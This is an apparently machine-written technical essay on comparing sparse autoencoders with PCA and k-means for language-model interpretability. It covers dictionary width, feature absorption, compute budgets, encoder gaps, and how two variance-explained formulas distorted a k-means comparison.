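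Absorption, however, got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also did worse on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few components can stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted signal, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on this test. ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 components but still had the lowest scores. Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, with up to a million components, showed the same overall pattern, with wider SAEs scoring better on reconstruction and autointerp but worse on absorption and separation of concepts.

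Wider dictionaries may do worse on this test because it deletes a fixed number of components. Twenty components are 0.5% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.03% of the widest. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with between 5 and 500 deletions, and most designs still got worse with width. Training may also explain the decline, since SAEs of every width got the same number of training steps.

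PCA has only one width, so how it compares with SAEs depends on the width of the SAE chosen. Widening an SAE from 4,000 to 65,000 components improves its reconstruction and autointerp scores but usually lowers its scores for separating concepts.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting causes the decline. In a wider dictionary, a concept that had one component often has several narrower ones. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a small SAE has a single component for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE has separate components for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Removing the concept from the larger SAE requires finding and deleting all of them.

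Absorption is closely related. Suppose a dictionary has one component for words that start with S and another for the word "short." Both should be active on "short." But if the component for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S," the general component can stay off, and the dictionary gives the same reconstruction with one active component instead of two. The general component is then active on most words that start with S but misses some, and it is hard to predict which. A wider dictionary has room for more specific components like the one for "short," so the general component can miss more words.

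Dorrell derives both splitting and absorption from the condition that, in an optimal dictionary, no component is active only when another one is. A component for "labrador" alongside one for "dog" breaks this rule. A dictionary can satisfy it by having a separate component for every breed (splitting) or by narrowing "dog" to mean all dogs except labradors (absorption). Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of components in a public GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but some on French text and code, so the condition isn't trivially true.

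The training loss would produce splitting even if the network had a general concept, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks one. The Matryoshka results fit this explanation. These SAEs must also reconstruct activations from small subsets of their components, which encourages them to keep the general ones, and they hold up better than the other designs as width grows. K-means can also split, since adding centres divides existing clusters, but PCA cannot, because its first k components stay the same however many one keeps.

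Splitting also puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage on any score that tests one component at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that when several components share a concept, each has only part of its effect and may fall below a fixed threshold. A low score can therefore mean the concept is spread across components rather than missing. Letting each method use a few components reduces the problem. In SAEBench, the advantage of SAEs over PCA at detecting concepts grows substantially when the classifier can use five components instead of one.

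### Picking the best of many components

Some scores have the opposite bias and favor wide dictionaries. If a score uses only the component that best matches a concept, a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a good match by luck.

Suppose the score is the correlation between a component's weights and a label over n examples, and that no component has any real connection with the label. Each measured correlation is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that it exceeds t is roughly e^(−nt²/2), so among m independent components about m × e^(−nt²/2) will exceed t. This number equals 1 when

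t = √(2 ln m / n),

which is approximately the largest correlation we should expect from chance alone.

With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 0.115 for 768 components, the number of principal components in GPT-2, and 0.149 for 65,536. (The true averages are slightly lower, about 0.10 and 0.14.) With only 100 examples, it gives 0.36 and 0.47. The wide dictionary therefore gets a higher score even when every correlation is due to chance. The formula assumes independent components, so a dictionary full of near-duplicates gains less from its width. The effect also matters little for strong matches, because thousands of unrelated components are very unlikely to exceed a true correlation of 0.8.

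The easiest remedy is to choose the component on one set of examples and score it on another. SAEBench tests how well a few components can identify a concept this way, using 4,000 examples for choosing and 1,000 for scoring. With this split, extra width no longer guarantees a higher score. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries did strictly worse on this test in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B.

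Another remedy is to measure how well each method does by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares 1,089 candidate locations in a language model, shuffles the labels many times and records the highest score across all locations after each shuffle. The real result then has to beat these maxima. Repeating the whole search after every shuffle is important. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a statistical study from outside interpretability, testing only the candidate that won on the real data raised the false positive rate to 10% with four candidates and 24% with eight. Repeating the search kept the rate at 3.3% and 4.0%.

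One can also give both methods the same number of candidates, for example by drawing 2,304 components at random from an SAE with 65,536. This removes the SAE's advantage of having more candidates, but it can put the SAE at a large disadvantage. If the SAE has exactly one good component for a concept, a random draw includes it only 3.5% of the time. Equal pools make more sense for scores that average over components. For scores that take the best component, I would keep the full dictionaries, choose the component on one set of examples, and score it on another.

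The same problem arises when researchers train many dictionaries and report the best. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares PCA with 15 SAEs of different widths and L0 values. At equal L0, the SAE dictionary was 7.6 times better than PCA at compressing the activations. But only one of the 15 SAEs was better than PCA at steering the model's output when compared at the same L0. That SAE, with 32,768 components, recovered 74.7% of the intended effect, while PCA recovered between 68.1% and 73.4% depending on L0. Changing only the random seed moved an SAE's result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so the single win may well have been luck.

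## Holding training compute, data and encoding effort equal

Two dictionaries with the same L0 and width can still differ greatly in the computation needed to fit them, the data used to fit them, and the computation needed to encode one activation afterwards. Matching one of these three quantities usually leaves the other two unmatched.

The data budget includes both the number of distinct activations and the total number used in training, counting repeats. For example, Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs for 5,000 steps of 256 activations each, or 1.28 million in total. These were drawn from a set of only 200,000, so each activation was used about six times on average.

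### Counting the operations

Suppose someone fits PCA, k-means with 16,384 centres and an SAE with 16,384 components to 200 million stored activations from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304). Karvonen and colleagues used the same number of activations to fit PCA. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation.

PCA needs the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation adds d² products to it, which takes about 2d² operations. Extracting the components from the finished matrix takes a small multiple of d³ operations, which is negligible here. K-means compares each activation with every centre, which takes about 2md operations per activation in each pass over the data. For SAEs, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard rule of six operations per parameter for each training example. An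 SAE has about 2md parameters, so training takes about 12md operations per activation.

| Method | Fitting, per activation | Fitting, 200 million activations | Encoding one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| K-means, one pass | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| K-means, ten passes | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| SAE, one pass | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁷ |

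The SAE takes about 43 times as much computation to fit as PCA. K-means takes less computation than the SAE with fewer than six passes over the data and more beyond six, so a claim about how much computation it takes means little without the number of passes.

These counts are rough. The SAE figure assumes full matrix products, but most components of a TopK SAE are inactive. Mudide and colleagues note that existing software can skip the inactive components in every step except the encoder's forward pass, which would reduce the cost to little more than 2md, about a sixth of the full figure. Counts for the same SAE can also differ by a factor of two between papers, depending on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts them as one and puts the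 cost of running a TopK SAE at d(m + k).

Giving PCA the SAE's budget would not help it, because PCA has an exact solution and 200 million activations are already about 87,000 per dimension. Equalising the computation therefore means giving the SAE less. With PCA's budget, the SAE in the table could train on only 4.7 million activations. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs of this width at several points in training and found that many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, about ten times that budget. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of width 4d on five times as much data as they gave PCA. By the same formulas, the SAE used about 120 times as much computation, assuming one pass over the data. Their result shows that SAEs reconstruct better than PCA when computation is plentiful, but not that they would do so with equal computation.

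### Equal steps and equal compute

Comparisons between SAEs usually hold the number of training steps equal. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens and point out that computation then grows in proportion to width. Their SAEs with 65,000 components therefore used 16 times as much computation as those with 4,000. At equal compute, the narrow SAEs could have trained on 8 billion tokens, or the wide ones on only 31 million.

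Equal steps do not necessarily favor the wide dictionary, because each of its components gets less training. With 64 components active per token, the average component is active on 7.8 million of the 500 million tokens in a dictionary of 4,096, but on only about 490,000 in a dictionary of 65,536. A TopK SAE learns from a token only through the components active on it, so each component of the wide dictionary gets a sixteenth as much training. Equal compute would reduce this further. This could explain some of the decline in concept separation that Karvonen and colleagues saw in wider dictionaries. Many metrics leveled off early, which suggests that the effect is small, but Karvonen and colleagues tracked only SAEs with 16,000 components and caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

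Some scores depend heavily on the length of training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trains SAEs from different random seeds and measures the share of components in one that have a close match in another. With 16,384 components, this share rose during training and reached 0.198 after 200 million activations. With 2,048 components, it was already 0.307 after 101 million. If two methods were trained for different lengths, a comparison of their stability would partly measure the training budget.

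The amount of data can also affect which method does better, even when each gets the same amount. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations with 100 known features in 47 dimensions. It compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for the best codes and updating the dictionary. As the training set grew to 1,000 examples, the correlation between the classical method's codes and the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. More data did not bring the SAEs up to the same level. A comparison with very few examples would have missed most of this difference. But at much larger scales, the classical method also failed to learn a good dictionary.

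### SAE designs compared at equal compute

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced an SAE that decides separately which components are active and how large their weights should be. Its training loss requires running the decoder twice, which adds up to 50% to the computation per step. To match training compute, they gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% more components. The gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction fidelity at every site they tested in three language models, the largest of them Gemma-7B.

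This is a demanding test, because the extra components also help the baseline reconstruct. But it doesn't match encoding effort. The gated design adds almost no computation to encoding, so the wider baseline uses about 50% more computation whenever someone runs it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also say that gating typically increases actual training time by much less than 50%, because much of that time goes to running the language model or loading stored activations.

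Mudide and colleagues compared their design at equal compute and at equal width, and the ranking reversed. A Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a small router that sends each activation to one of them. With N experts, it can therefore have N times as many components at about the same cost per activation. In GPT-2, they trained each SAE on about 820 million tokens:

- At equal compute, each expert had 24,576 components, as many as the whole TopK SAE. With up to eight experts, the Switch SAEs had up to 196,608 components, and they reconstructed better than TopK at a given L0.
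- At equal width, 16 to 128 experts shared 24,576 components. The Switch SAEs then reconstructed worse than TopK, though mostly better than the ReLU and gated designs, while using far less computation.

Mudide and colleagues suggest that duplicates take up some of the experts' capacity, since a feature that occurs in several groups of activations needs a component for each group. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of components had a near-duplicate, compared with none in the TopK SAE. Sharing a fixed width among experts also reduces the variance explained more for some sources of activations than for others. In a separate test with eight experts in layer 8 of GPT-2, it fell only from 0.989 to 0.987 in the residual stream, but from 0.782 to 0.733 for the output of the layer's feed-forward block.

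The most relevant comparison depends on which resource is limited. The Switch SAE is the better choice for someone with limited training compute, while TopK is probably better for someone who has to store or inspect every component.

Later work still reports computation alongside quality. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* plots variance explained against the number of operations. The encoder it proposes computes two short lists of numbers and combines every entry of one with every entry of the other. Two lists of eight, for example, give 64 components with the computation needed for 16. In most settings this saves a lot of computation and changes the variance explained only slightly. Such a plot is more useful than a single matched pair because readers can compare the designs at their own compute budget.

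Mendoza-Smith's 2026 experiments on Pythia-70M show why comparisons should report training compute alongside parameter count. The wide SAE with 200 numbers per component recovered 0.902 of the loss. An ordinary SAE pruned to the same 200 numbers per component and then retrained recovered 0.934, but it needed two training runs instead of one.

### One-pass and iterative encoders

An SAE's encoder computes all the weights at once, so it can count the same part of an activation twice when components overlap. For example, with the components (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) and the activation (1.2, 1), the dot products are 1.2, 1.56 and 1. If the encoder reuses these directions and keeps the two largest values, the reconstruction is 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.56 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.45, 0.94), which is far too large in the first dimension. Matching pursuit, which picks one component at a time, starts with the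 second component, then adds the third with a weight of 0.064 and gets (1.25, 1). The dictionary and the L0 are the same, but the squared error is 0.002 instead of 1.56. A trained encoder can learn directions that reduce this double counting, so the example exaggerates the problem.

The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best available code. "Amortised" means that one trained function replaces a separate search for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder cannot do this in general.

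Suppose that every activation has the form Dz, that D has more components than dimensions (m > d), and that any two components can be active together. Leaving out biases, the encoder computes WDz and sets negative entries to zero. Write G for the matrix WD. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

- If only component i is active, with a weight of 1, the encoder must return 1 for it. So Gᵢᵢ = 1.
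- If components i and j are both active with a weight of 1, the encoder must still return 1 for i. So Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1, and Gᵢⱼ = 0.
- The same holds for every pair, so G must be the identity matrix, which has rank m.
- But G is the product of W and D, and the activations between them have only d dimensions. Its rank is therefore at most d, which is less than m, so no such encoder exists.

The theorem shows that a one-pass encoder can't perfectly recover every possible sparse code, even when an iterative search could. But O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a one-pass encoder may still recover most codes approximately if they come from a favorable distribution. The theorem also doesn't quantify the gap between the two methods.

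PCA and k-means encoders always find the best code for their dictionaries, but an SAE's usual encoder can miss it. When it does, comparing the SAE with either method understates the quality of the SAE's dictionary.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial activations with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than the SAE encoder, and an iterative search starting from the SAE's code did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the SAE. The operation counts behind their compute comparisons are hard to check because the printed formulas multiply the matrix products by the number of examples for only some methods.

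For GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 components on 406 million tokens. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower normalised error than the SAE (0.055 compared with 0.061) and a lower L0 (31 compared with 36). But its hidden layer has 8,448 units, so it needs about 11.5 times as many encoder parameters and operations per activation. The result shows that a better encoder helps, but not that it is the best use of that much computation. The iterative method had a higher error (0.070) but a lower L0 (about 19), so it is unclear whether it did better or worse. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised it for this scale.

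In larger, carefully trained SAEs, changing only the encoder seems to help less. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) replaced the encoders of public Gemma-2-9B SAEs with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. They kept the dictionaries and the L0 of each code the same. The fraction of variance unexplained fell by 3 to 5%, but the part of the error that no linear function of the activation can predict hardly changed. They suspect that gradient pursuit mainly corrects simple faults, such as weights that are systematically too small.

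Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with artificial data. Replacing the SAE encoders with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for computing sparse codes, did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features. When FISTA used the true dictionary instead of the SAEs' dictionaries, it recovered the features almost perfectly. No encoder could fix the SAEs' dictionaries, because their components pointed in substantially wrong directions.

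These findings are compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' results. An encoder can lose information even with a perfect dictionary, but the dictionary an SAE learns may be the bigger problem. The encoder may also cause some of the dictionary's flaws, because the two train together and the components adapt to the codes the encoder produces. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't undo this adaptation.

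### Scoring dictionaries with a common encoder

To compare dictionaries separately from their encoders, one can freeze all the dictionaries and encode every activation with the same algorithm at the same L0. One option is orthogonal matching pursuit, which works like matching pursuit but recalculates all the active weights after choosing each new dictionary element. With PCA's orthogonal components, it gives the same code as adaptive PCA, so that baseline doesn't change. The rule about negative weights also has to be the same for every dictionary, or at least stated.

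Using the same encoder for both SAEs can change their ranking. In one of Mendoza-Smith's comparisons at equal decoder size, in Qwen2.5-3B, the ordinary SAE recovered more of the loss than the wide one when each used its own encoder (0.906 against 0.894). When both used orthogonal matching pursuit, the wide one was slightly ahead (0.914 against 0.909). Across the SAEs tested this way, orthogonal matching pursuit raised the fraction of loss recovered by 0.014 to 0.118 for the wide ones but only 0.003 to 0.007 for the ordinary ones. This is expected, since the ordinary SAEs had fewer components than dimensions, so their components had less need to overlap.

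The main objection is that the encoder is part of the method. People who use an SAE normally run its own encoder, and a description of when a component is active describes what that encoder does. A dictionary that works well only with a slow search may be of little use to them. Another worry, which O'Neill and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues, is that a powerful encoder could find features that the language model itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many rounds of computation, so there is little reason to limit the encoder to one simple step. In their GPT-2 experiment, the more complex encoder's components also had clearly higher autointerp scores than the SAE's. That reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because a component can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

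Better codes also don't improve every score. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which reviews work on iterative encoders, matching-pursuit SAEs in Gemma-2-2B reconstruct activations better than one-pass designs but take much longer to train and do worse when a classifier has to detect concepts from a few components.

Using a common encoder is the right way to test whether a set of directions is good, but choosing between methods calls for testing each with its own encoder. Reporting both results takes little extra work once the dictionaries exist, and a large difference between them suggests a weak encoder.

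### When the cost matters

Fitting a decomposition often takes less compute than collecting the activations. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion parameters outside its vocabulary table, and running it up to the middle layer uses half of them, at about two operations each. That makes 2 × 10⁹ operations per token, or 4 × 10¹⁷ for 200 million tokens, which is more than four times the compute used to train the SAE in the table above. With collection included, the SAE takes only about 1.2 times as much compute as PCA on the same activations, compared with 43 times for fitting alone.

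The amount of data then matters more than the fitting method. If one million activations are enough for PCA, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments, PCA's total falls to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and an SAE that needs 200 million activations takes about 240 times as many operations. Reported training times suggest that running the language model takes up much of the compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an SAE for a language model takes about 12 hours to train on 1.5 billion tokens with one H100 processor. An SAE for artificial data, which needs no language model, takes 20 to 30 minutes for 200 million examples. The first takes three to five times as long per example, although differences in size may explain some of this.

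The compute used to fit an SAE is irrelevant to someone who downloads a public one, and it matters little for a dictionary that many people will use for a long time. It matters much more to someone who needs a new dictionary for every layer or training checkpoint of a model, or who wants to repeat each fit with several random seeds. Storing the activations avoids recomputing them when several dictionaries share them, but 200 million activations from Gemma-2-2B take up about 0.9 terabytes at two bytes per number. In a specialised field with little text, the amount of data may limit training before compute does.

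Encoding effort matters most for monitoring a model on every token. One pass through the SAE encoder in the table takes about 1.5% as many operations as running Gemma-2-2B. Matching pursuit with 64 active components repeats the comparison with the dictionary 64 times, which takes nearly as many operations as the model itself. The measured slowdown can be even larger. Mendoza-Smith measured about 1.8 million tokens per second for the trained encoder and 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit on the same processor, a factor of nearly 140. The slower speed is acceptable for studying a few million tokens once, but probably not for continuous monitoring.

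## Two formulas for variance explained, and a clustering result they distorted

Comparing the variance explained by two methods is fair only if both numbers come from the same formula, even when the methods have the same L0, width and training budget. Researchers use the term "variance explained" for at least two formulas. In one widely discussed experiment, mixing them made k-means look as good as SAEs with a hundred active components.

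### Total error and average ratios

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who posts online as StefanHex, set out the two formulas side by side. For token n, let eₙ = ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² be the squared reconstruction error and sₙ = ‖xₙ − μ‖² the squared distance of the activation from the mean activation μ. The first formula divides the total error by the total variance:

total FVU = (e₁ + … + e_N) / (s₁ + … + s_N).

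The second computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios:

per-token FVU = (e₁/s₁ + … + e_N/s_N) / N.

In both cases, variance explained is one minus the FVU. The first formula is the usual one in statistics, and Delisle and Tan used it in their comparisons of SAEs with PCA. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) writes it out and explains that an FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the method does no better than always returning the mean, and values above 1 are possible.

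Heimersheim prefers the first formula and could not think of a sensible quantity that the second one measures. But at the time, SAEBench and SAELens, a popular library for training and evaluating SAEs, both used the second. The difference is easy to miss in code. One reader thought that SAELens summed the errors and the variances separately before dividing, as the first formula requires. Heimersheim replied that the code sums over the d numbers within each activation, divides the error by the variance, and only then averages over tokens. The reader suspected a bug, because this divides by sₙ, which can be close to zero.

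He also wrote that he was discussing with SAEBench's maintainers whether to switch formulas or offer both. The code has kept changing since then, though according to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the maintainers keep a frozen version that reproduces the results in their paper. A variance-explained score from either library is therefore hard to interpret without the version number. The main reconstruction score in Karvonen and colleagues' paper is loss recovered, so its published rankings don't depend on which variance-explained formula is used.

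### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose we score two methods, P and Q, on two tokens, the first far from the mean and the second close to it.

| | Far token | Near token | Total FVU | Per-token FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 100 | 1 | | |
| Squared error of P | 10 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.50 |
| Squared error of Q | 20 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.15 |

P does better by the first formula and Q by the second. The far token accounts for 99% of the total variance, so the first formula mostly measures how well each method reconstructs that token. The second formula weights both tokens equally, and P does worse because it misses 90% of the near one. One unit of squared error on the near token raises the per-token FVU a hundred times as much as one unit on the far token.

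The gap between the two has a simple form. If rₙ = eₙ/sₙ is the ratio for token n, the total FVU is the average of these ratios weighted by sₙ, and so

total FVU − per-token FVU = Cov(r, s) / mean(s).

The formulas agree exactly when a method's relative error is unrelated to how far tokens are from the mean. If the relative error is larger near the mean, as it is for P, the per-token formula gives the worse score.

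A few tokens very far from the mean can dominate the total formula, while a single token very close to the mean can distort the per-token one. On the six activations used earlier to compare the methods, k-means with three centres has a total FVU of 0.10 and a per-token FVU of 0.16. Adding the activation (0.5, 0) without refitting anything raises the total FVU to 0.18 and the per-token FVU to 3.7. The new activation's squared distance from the mean is only 0.25, but the nearest centre is (3, 0), so its squared error is 6.25 and the ratio is 25. By the per-token formula, variance explained falls from 84% to minus 271%.

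The two formulas usually disagree less than this on real data. Heimersheim scored several SAEs with both and found the results roughly proportional, although the ratio differed between two layers of the same model. Either formula is therefore fairly safe for comparing SAEs with each other, as long as the same one is used throughout. Comparing different kinds of methods is riskier, because they may make their errors on different tokens.

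### The k-means experiment

Heimersheim ran into the problem while asking whether the high variance explained by SAEs is evidence for superposition. SAEs can reconstruct activations of 512 numbers from about 100 active components with little error. This may be because activations are sums of a few features, or because they form clusters that SAEs exploit. If clusters are the explanation, an ordinary clustering method should reconstruct them about as well.

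Heimersheim tested this on Pythia-70M, using the residual stream after layers 3 and 4. He fitted k-means with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, the same widths as the public SAEs he compared it with. His code fits the clusters on 100,000 tokens of web text and scores them on another 100,000. He also plotted results for a million training tokens. The SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their evaluation results.

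Heimersheim first reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance with a single active component, and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. There was reason to doubt this, because a TopK SAE with k = 1 can closely imitate k-means. His code builds one by subtracting the mean, rescaling each cluster centre to length 1, and keeping the component with the largest dot product. This SAE did slightly better than ordinary k-means because the weight on its active component can vary. An SAE of the same width with 20 active components should do better still, unless its training went badly wrong.

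A commenter raised this objection after trying to reproduce the result and getting only 60% on Pythia. Using Heimersheim's scoring code raised the figure to 72%, but the commenter noticed that the code did not subtract the mean when computing the variance. Heimersheim fixed this, and the numbers barely changed. The larger problem was that he had scored the clusters with the total formula, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia used the per-token formula.

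After he applied the total formula to everything, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. That is comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often explain more than 90%. The top figure for k-means fell only from 90% to 87%, so most of the change in the comparison probably came from rescoring the SAEs. If so, the per-token formula had understated how much variance the SAEs explained, because their relative errors were larger on tokens near the mean.

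Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result is not evidence for or against SAEs. When he plotted the scores against L0 on a logarithmic scale, k-means and the SAEs lay roughly on one straight line, so k-means does about as well as one would expect from an SAE with a single active component. He also found that applying PCA first and then clustering what was left did roughly as well as basic SAEs. His code removed one cluster for each principal component it added, so the total width stayed the same.

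Budd and colleagues found a similar ordering in a toy experiment with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. Their TopK SAEs consistently had a lower squared error than k-means, but they had a higher error than k-means with one principal component added inside each cluster.

### What the corrected comparison leaves open

A commenter repeated the test in GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters. K-means explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with an L0 of 32 explained about 95%, so k-means left more than twice as much unexplained. In an earlier GPT-2 test, a TopK SAE needed only 4 active components to do about as well as k-means. The 87% and 95% figures also depend heavily on the choice of layer and tokens, because a single direction holds 97% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data.

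Another commenter asked whether the training was fair, since k-means normally passes over its data many times while an SAE may train on each token only once. Repeated passes help a method fit its training data, but the SAEs probably had far more data. If they had 500 million tokens, like the SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, k-means would need 5,000 passes over its 100,000 tokens to process as many. With 16,384 clusters, k-means had only about six tokens per cluster, so the centres are noisy and more data would probably help.

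The code favors k-means by shuffling the tokens before dividing them into training and evaluation sets. Tokens from the same 128-token passage can end up in both sets, so a cluster that closely fits one passage may raise the evaluation score by reconstructing other tokens from that passage. Splitting by document would avoid this.

Heimersheim also wanted to know how well k-means does on random data. He tentatively got 70 to 85%, but warned readers not to trust the figure because he had not checked the code. It can't be right for random data that vary equally in all directions. Naming one of 16,384 centres takes 14 bits, and a standard result in information theory limits the variance that 14 bits can explain in 512 such dimensions to

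1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) ≈ 3.7%.

If the figure is correct, the random data must have varied much more in some directions than in others, as real activations do. A high k-means score would then mostly reflect uneven variance across directions and would be weak evidence of clusters. A useful control would be random data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, scored with the same formula.

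Explaining the same amount of variance would not make the two methods equivalent. Heimersheim suggested that SAEs might do much better on downstream loss. He also looked briefly at the clusters, which seemed to correspond to related words and contexts, much as SAE components do, but he did not test this systematically.

### The mean in the numerator and the denominator

Agreeing on the total formula still leaves some choices, starting with the mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, divide the squared error by the total squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean. They point out that this measures the share of the squared norm that the reconstruction recovers, although people customarily call it explained variance. The two denominators are related by

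average of ‖x‖² = variance + ‖μ‖².

If the squared length of the mean equals the variance, the uncentred denominator is twice the centred one. A method that explains 80% of the variance then scores 90%, and one that always returns the mean scores 50% instead of 0%. The choice of formula hardly mattered in Heimersheim's experiment, but in a layer with a large mean it could hide most of the difference between two methods.

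Some definitions subtract a mean from the error as well. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sums the variance of the error over all dimensions and divides by the summed variance of the activations. Variance ignores constant offsets, so adding the same wrong vector to every reconstruction would not change the score, although the language model might behave quite differently. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines FVU as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which has the same effect if Var is taken literally. K-means and PCA with a fixed set of components both have an average error of exactly zero on their training data, so the problem can arise for them only on new data.

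The mean can also come from different data. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training activations, while *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of image models, uses the mean of each batch. Using any point other than the mean of the scored tokens increases the denominator by the squared distance between that point and the mean. The increase is usually small when the training and evaluation text are of the same kind, but it could matter for a dictionary trained on web text and scored on code.

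Averaging FVU over batches partly reproduces the per-token formula. Each batch counts equally, however much its activations vary, so an error in a batch of similar tokens raises the average more than the same error in a varied batch. This effect shrinks as batches get larger and more mixed. Summing the errors and variances over the whole dataset before dividing avoids it.

### How scaling changes the weights

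Multiplying every activation by the same constant changes the squared error but not the FVU, because the error and the variance scale by the same factor. Raw squared error is therefore a poor basis for comparing layers or papers. Some code also averages the error over the d dimensions instead of summing it, which makes the reported error 768 times smaller in GPT-2.

Scaling the activations by a single constant can still affect training. In a loss with a sparsity penalty, doubling the activations multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty by only two, so the same λ penalises half as strongly relative to the error. If the training code first divides the error by the variance, the error term stays the same and the penalty becomes twice as strong. Either way, the same λ can give different sparsity at different scales. To make settings carry over between layers and models, Karvonen and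 colleagues scaled the activations to an average squared length of 1 during training. They then built the constant into the finished SAE's weights so that the SAE works on the original activations.

Scaling tokens or dimensions separately changes the FVU. If one subtracts the mean and then divides each activation and its reconstruction by the length of that activation, every token is at distance 1 from the old mean. Dividing the total error by the total squared distance then gives exactly the per-token FVU. Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation gives a third version, which Heimersheim also mentions. It averages the FVUs of the individual dimensions, so a dimension that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. Unlike the total formula, this version depends on the choice of axes.

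*SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for four blocks of an image-generating model, measures FVU on the normalised activations that its encoder receives. It reports an average FVU of 0.400, compared with 0.492 for separate SAEs of the same width. This is a reasonable way to evaluate the encoder and decoder, but the values are comparable with FVUs on raw activations only if the normalisation multiplies all activations by the same constant.

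### Which tokens to count

A small number of tokens can determine the total FVU. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a few tokens, including the first in every text, have activations ten to a hundred times as long as any others. The SAEs they used reconstruct these tokens badly. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens are of this kind, but they account for essentially all of the reconstruction error. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore exclude any token whose activation has a squared length more than 20 times the median for its layer. This removes at most 0.9% of tokens in any of their five models and changes the score by less than 0.03 in all but Qwen3-8B.

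Such tokens can also make a method look better than it is. For example, the first token in a 128-token passage might have a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and the others 1 each. If k-means uses one centre only for first tokens and reconstructs them perfectly, but explains only half the variance of the rest, the total formula gives it 72% with the first token included and 50% without it. The per-token formula gives about 50% in both cases.

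This may have affected the k-means experiment too. Heimersheim's code keeps every position, while Karvonen and colleagues leave out beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens because some public SAEs were never trained on them. Two methods can therefore be scored with the same formula but on different tokens. The safest approach is to run every method on the same stored activations, score them all with one script, and report the result with and without the extreme tokens.

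Leaving out the first position is not always enough. Delisle and Tan found that doing so reduces the share of variance along the largest principal component from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

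## When one direction holds most of the variance

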